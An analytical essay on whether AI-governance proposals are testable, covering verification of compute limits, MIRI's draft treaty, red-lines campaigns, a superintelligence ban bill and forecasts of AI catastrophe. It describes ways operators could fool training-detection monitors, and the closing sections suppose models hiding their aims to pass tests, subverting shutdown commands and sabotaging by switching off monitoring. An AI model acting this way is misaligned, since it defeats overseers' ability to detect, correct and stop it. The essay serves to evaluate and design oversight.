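Several weak layers can add up to a strong check. Six layers that each catch 30 per cent of violations would together catch about 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶) if they failed independently. But a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Those two layers would catch 51 per cent of violations if they failed independently, but only 30 per cent if they always failed together. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", a prediction nobody has tested.

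The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and says that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Its main conclusion is that states could "eventually" verify compliance. This has no deadline, so no failure could contradict it. A testable version would be "by the end of 2028, a skilled team with six months to prepare will fail to hide a 1,000-chip training run from inspectors who use any three layers of verification".

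### What the trials of 2026 found

Researchers have begun to test the sensors. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

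The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times the normal amount of computing to reach the same result.

The researchers simulated all the power readings and chose how much the power would fluctuate when a data centre runs finished models. The software also detects a rhythm without identifying its cause, so other rhythmic work could set it off. Under a treaty, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. If inspectors judged 500 sites once a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they would wrongly suspect a site about 180 times a year. Because of these limits, an alarm could justify a closer look but not an accusation.

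*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on real hardware, though only on a single chip running a small model. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power cable, recorded the current during permitted work, and had software flag anything that looked different. The software, which had been given no examples of training, caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

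The weak point was the recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording usually made the monitor raise alarms almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. But some flawed recordings made the monitor miss every hidden burst and raise no alarms, as it would with an honest operator. Kimpson proposes running some training openly to see whether the monitor reacts. A working monitor flagged all of it and a failed one flagged 0.17 per cent. Planting dangerous models tests an auditor in the same way. The open training did not expose every kind of bad recording, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

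When declared work is rerun as a check, an operator whose results do not match can blame rounding, because chips that do many approximate calculations at once can give slightly different answers each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) weakens that excuse. In its experiments, modern software for running trained models reproduced its output exactly, provided the checker knew certain settings. Duhem's point was that a failed test can be blamed on any of several assumptions, and this result removes one of them.

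*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that would take a digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. Nobody has built the demonstration device yet. Its designers left hidden data centres out of scope, and the other three projects do not address them either.

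### A treaty with numbers in it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI wrote the full text of a possible treaty. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. Most of the treaty's main limits are numbers.

| Subject | Limit in the draft |
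|---|---|
| Training a new model | Forbidden above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval above 10²² |
| Further training of an existing model | Forbidden above 10²³ operations |
| Clusters stronger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Register of these clusters | Due within 120 days, then every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country |
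| Leaving the treaty | 12 months' notice |

Each country would first find its clusters, register them and move them into monitored facilities. To train a medium-sized model, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing. Inspectors would then monitor the chips with cameras and power meters, and by rerunning declared work.

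The clairvoyant could apply almost every line of the table. The limits would also forbid things that developers already do, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum permitted compute. One clause deals well with immature verification technology. If the treaty's technical body decides that it can't verify what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, which prevents the technology's limits from creating a loophole.

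Scher and colleagues wrote that their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". They left the exact definition of an AI chip and many monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written. Citing an earlier estimate, they expected secure monitoring features inside chips to take another two to five years to develop. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

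Other clauses are as vague as any in a company's policy. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", and it lets its technical body permit larger training runs for activities that the body's head considers safe.

The inspection clause is weaker than it looks, because inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection on its own soil, and the 24-hour deadline starts only after both have agreed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the clause, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expected both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which is realistic but leaves verification dependent on intelligence work of unknown effectiveness.

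### Clear limits and uncertain detection

The limit "no more than 16 chips outside a monitored facility" defines a breach exactly, but a breach might go unnoticed. Scher and colleagues thought a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They thought it was unclear how easy 1,000 chips would be to find, and that clusters below 100 might be quite difficult.

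They chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A larger hidden cluster would need proportionally less time if it worked as efficiently.

| Hidden chips | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |
| 100 | Close to quite difficult | 4 months |
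| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |

The dangerous case in the table is a cluster of 1,000 chips. A cheat with that many could finish a forbidden training run in less than two weeks, and the treaty's drafters do not know whether anyone would find the cluster. Baker and colleagues set the scope of their scheme at thousands of chips, so it might miss the cluster too.

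Progress in software makes this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could train, in about 81 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

A false alarm could be as damaging as a missed violation. The draft lets a country sabotage or destroy another country's AI hardware as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that the other country is working towards superintelligence. The council reviews the attack afterwards.

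In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept that sentence in the conference proceedings the following July, after eight more months of progress in chips and software. A claim like this needs a date and a way to find out if it was wrong. Two friendly governments could run a small test, in which one hides 1,000 chips and the other has three months to find them.

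### An agreement by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked for an international agreement on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. It urged governments to reach one by the end of 2026 and to make it "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

Few campaigns set such a clear deadline, and the organisers deserve credit for it. But the call is a request, so no government will have broken a commitment if the year ends without an agreement.

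The Global Call for AI Red Lines is much less clear about what should be agreed. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter does not call for any specific red lines. That probably made it easier to sign, and by July 2026 it listed more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations.

Suppose that 20 countries sign a single page on 30 December forbidding AI systems to launch nuclear weapons, with no inspections and no penalties. Some supporters would celebrate and others would call it a failure, and the letter could not settle the argument. (The United States and China had already agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Scher and colleagues.) The organisers could have avoided this by adding a paragraph like the following:

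> We will count this call as answered if, by 31 December 2026, at least 30 states, including the United States and China, have signed a text that forbids at least three named uses or abilities of AI, gives a named body the right to inspect, and states what happens to a violator.

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, no agreement of this kind appears to exist. The closest is the White House Accord, which was signed by companies rather than states. Unless that changes soon, the fair verdict on 1 January will be that governments did not do what the call asked. The organisers could then set a new date, but they should say that the old one was missed.

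### A condition that nobody could show to be met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

A promise to act "some day" can't be broken, because there is always more time to keep it. Similarly, if a ban's end condition is vague, no one can tell when the ban should end. If no observation could show that the condition has been met, the ban is permanent in effect, and people who want a permanent ban can describe it as temporary. The vagueness could also help opponents of the ban, since a government eager to lift it could gather 30 friendly scientists and announce a consensus.

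The Statement is more testable than it first looks, because it requires agreement about safety, which a survey can measure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about the long-run outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of something extremely bad, such as human extinction. By any reasonable standard, there was no consensus on safety then. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the campaign's own poll found 64 per cent in favour of the ban and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo. Lifting the ban would require asking people a different question, whether they want to go ahead.

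With invented numbers, a measurable version might read:

> The ban ends when two surveys, a year apart, give the same result. At least 80 per cent of 1,000 AI researchers must put the chance of losing control under a published plan below 1 in 10,000, and at least 60 per cent of adults in each member state must want the plan to go ahead. The researchers are chosen at random from the authors at five named conferences, excluding anyone employed by a developer.

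The clairvoyant could apply this, though it has problems of its own. Enthusiasts may be likelier to answer, and researchers can agree and be wrong. There is also a deeper difficulty, which is that the best evidence about a superintelligence would come from building one, and the ban forbids that. An alternative is to relax the ban in steps and to measure evidence instead of opinion:

> Developers may train models with up to ten times today's limit once they have found 95 of 100 hidden objectives that outside teams planted in models at today's limit.

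Campaigners may well think this too permissive, because success at one size does not guarantee success at the next. They could then ask for 100 out of 100, or for smaller steps, and either demand would be clear to everyone.

### Who has to prove it

Supporters of a ban can answer that it isn't their job to say what would prove superintelligence safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between scientists, puts the onus on developers to show that their systems will not cross red lines, and suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Drug companies similarly have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

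Placing the burden of proof on developers is a good reply to anyone who wants campaigners to prove that disaster is certain. If a mistake might be irreversible, it makes sense for the people who want to take the risk to produce the evidence. But assigning the burden doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. A drug company can find out beforehand which trials the regulator wants, whereas the Statement gives developers no such list, so they would not know what to prove even if they accepted the burden.

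MIRI's draft treaty is only slightly better here. It has no end date, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting its limits might include a "years-long track record" of solving problems in AI alignment. Reviewers could at least inspect such a record, but Scher and colleagues do not say how many years it should cover or which problems it should include.

A bill from March 2026 would stop all construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Anyone could check whether such a law exists. The bill's text, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes the Statement's two conditions among its reasons, but does not make the end of the moratorium depend on them. The drawback of this simple test is that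 Congress could vote to end the moratorium even if nobody had become any safer.

### Turning superintelligence into a legal term

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and an instruction to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet available, so the first readers could judge only a summary.

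In that summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Common Dreams reported that the bill would also prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

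*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objected that the bill covers systems that already exist. The summary's wording supports this. It uses the word "match", which does not require a model to be better than anyone, and today's leading models match skilled people in programming, mathematics and much else. Almost any good coding model can also subvert a shutdown command if given an administrator's password.

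A definition that covers ChatGPT forbids a great deal and has plenty of content by Popper's measure, so this criticism differs from the usual complaint that a proposal forbids nothing. If the sponsors want to ban existing systems, the objection is about whether that is wise; otherwise, the definition is broader than they intend. Either way, a developer needs to know whether an average adult's or an expert's performance counts, and how many tasks make a "broad range".

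Disempowering humanity raises the opposite problem, because only the disaster itself would prove conclusively that an AI could do it. MIRI's draft has a very similar definition, based on whether an AI could destroy humanity, but adds a useful rule that anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A court would then only have to count the operations used in training. The Act could treat shutdown similarly, for example by banning any model that prevents or delays its own shutdown more than once in 1,000 staged trials with ordinary staff permissions.

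The end of the pause is easier to recognise than the end of the Statement's ban, because anyone can check whether a regulator has published its rules. The bill has not become law. In November, Reason reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

The table scores each proposal's central condition as if governments had adopted it. It leaves out escape clauses, which negotiators would probably add or remove.

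| Proposal | Central condition | Wording | Outside detection | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | No training above 10²⁴ operations | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Red Lines call | An agreement by the end of 2026 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until there is consensus and public support | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No system that matches people across a broad range of tasks | 3 | 6 | 3 |
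| Data-centre moratorium | No new AI data centres until a law allows them | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The bluntest proposal is by far the most testable because a half-built data centre is easy to define and hard to hide, though this doesn't show that the proposal should be adopted.

### Are predictions of disaster unfalsifiable?

The treaty, the Statement and the Act all draw on a prediction that superintelligence might kill or disempower everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI stated it most starkly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book does not contain the evidence needed to support its title. They argued that its comparison of AI training with evolution fails because developers have much finer control over training than evolution had over human minds, and that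 developers have made models safer step by step. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer.

The book's title is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive 20 years later. Its defenders would have to define superintelligence beforehand, or they could always say that the system built wasn't one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty makes the weaker claim that catastrophe is "the most likely outcome", which surviving one superintelligence would not refute. Both claims are hard to test in practice because the decisive test might leave nobody alive to learn the result.

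So the useful question is whether the pessimists' theory predicts anything different from the optimists' about the next few years. After an observation E, the odds in favour of the pessimists change by a factor of

P(E if the pessimists are right) ÷ P(E if the optimists are right).

Suppose pessimists expect the next model to pass a test of good behaviour with 90 per cent probability, because a dangerous model would hide its aims, and optimists expect 95 per cent. A pass would cut the odds that the pessimists are right by about 5 per cent, and a failure would double them. Ten independent passes would cut the odds by about 40 per cent.

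If a dangerous model would pass a test exactly as often as a safe one, it would also fail exactly as often. A pessimist who dismisses good behaviour as evidence for this reason therefore can't treat a failure as evidence of danger. Anyone who cites the attack on Hugging Face as support for the book's argument has to accept that a long run of models with no such incidents would count against that argument, at least a little.

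When an online forum for effective altruists republished the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a reader objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. The reader is partly right, since engineers can judge a bridge unsafe before anyone drives across it. But they use theories that have survived tests on thousands of other bridges, and no theory of superintelligence has a comparable record. The argument's premises can still be tested separately, for instance by checking whether models acquire goals that their developers did not intend, and whether further training removes those goals or only hides them.

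The same test applies to predictions of safety. Anyone who claims that "developers will fix problems as they arise" can treat each failure short of a catastrophe as a lesson learned, and a catastrophe would refute the claim too late to be of use. An optimist who treats the Hugging Face attack as a useful warning should therefore say how many more such warnings it would take to change their mind.

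Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify their treaty, so the campaigners' case also doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty. This position is easier to defend, although the 10 per cent comes from expert opinion and no single outcome could show it to be wrong.

Each side could commit to a forecast about something smaller. Each year, outside testers might give every leading developer's newest model 10,000 long tasks in which it would do better by switching off its monitoring. Half the tasks would be easy to recognise as tests, and half would be copied from real work. If the optimists are right, the rate of sabotage should fall in both halves from one generation of models to the next. The pessimists should expect it to fall mainly in the half the models can recognise as tests.
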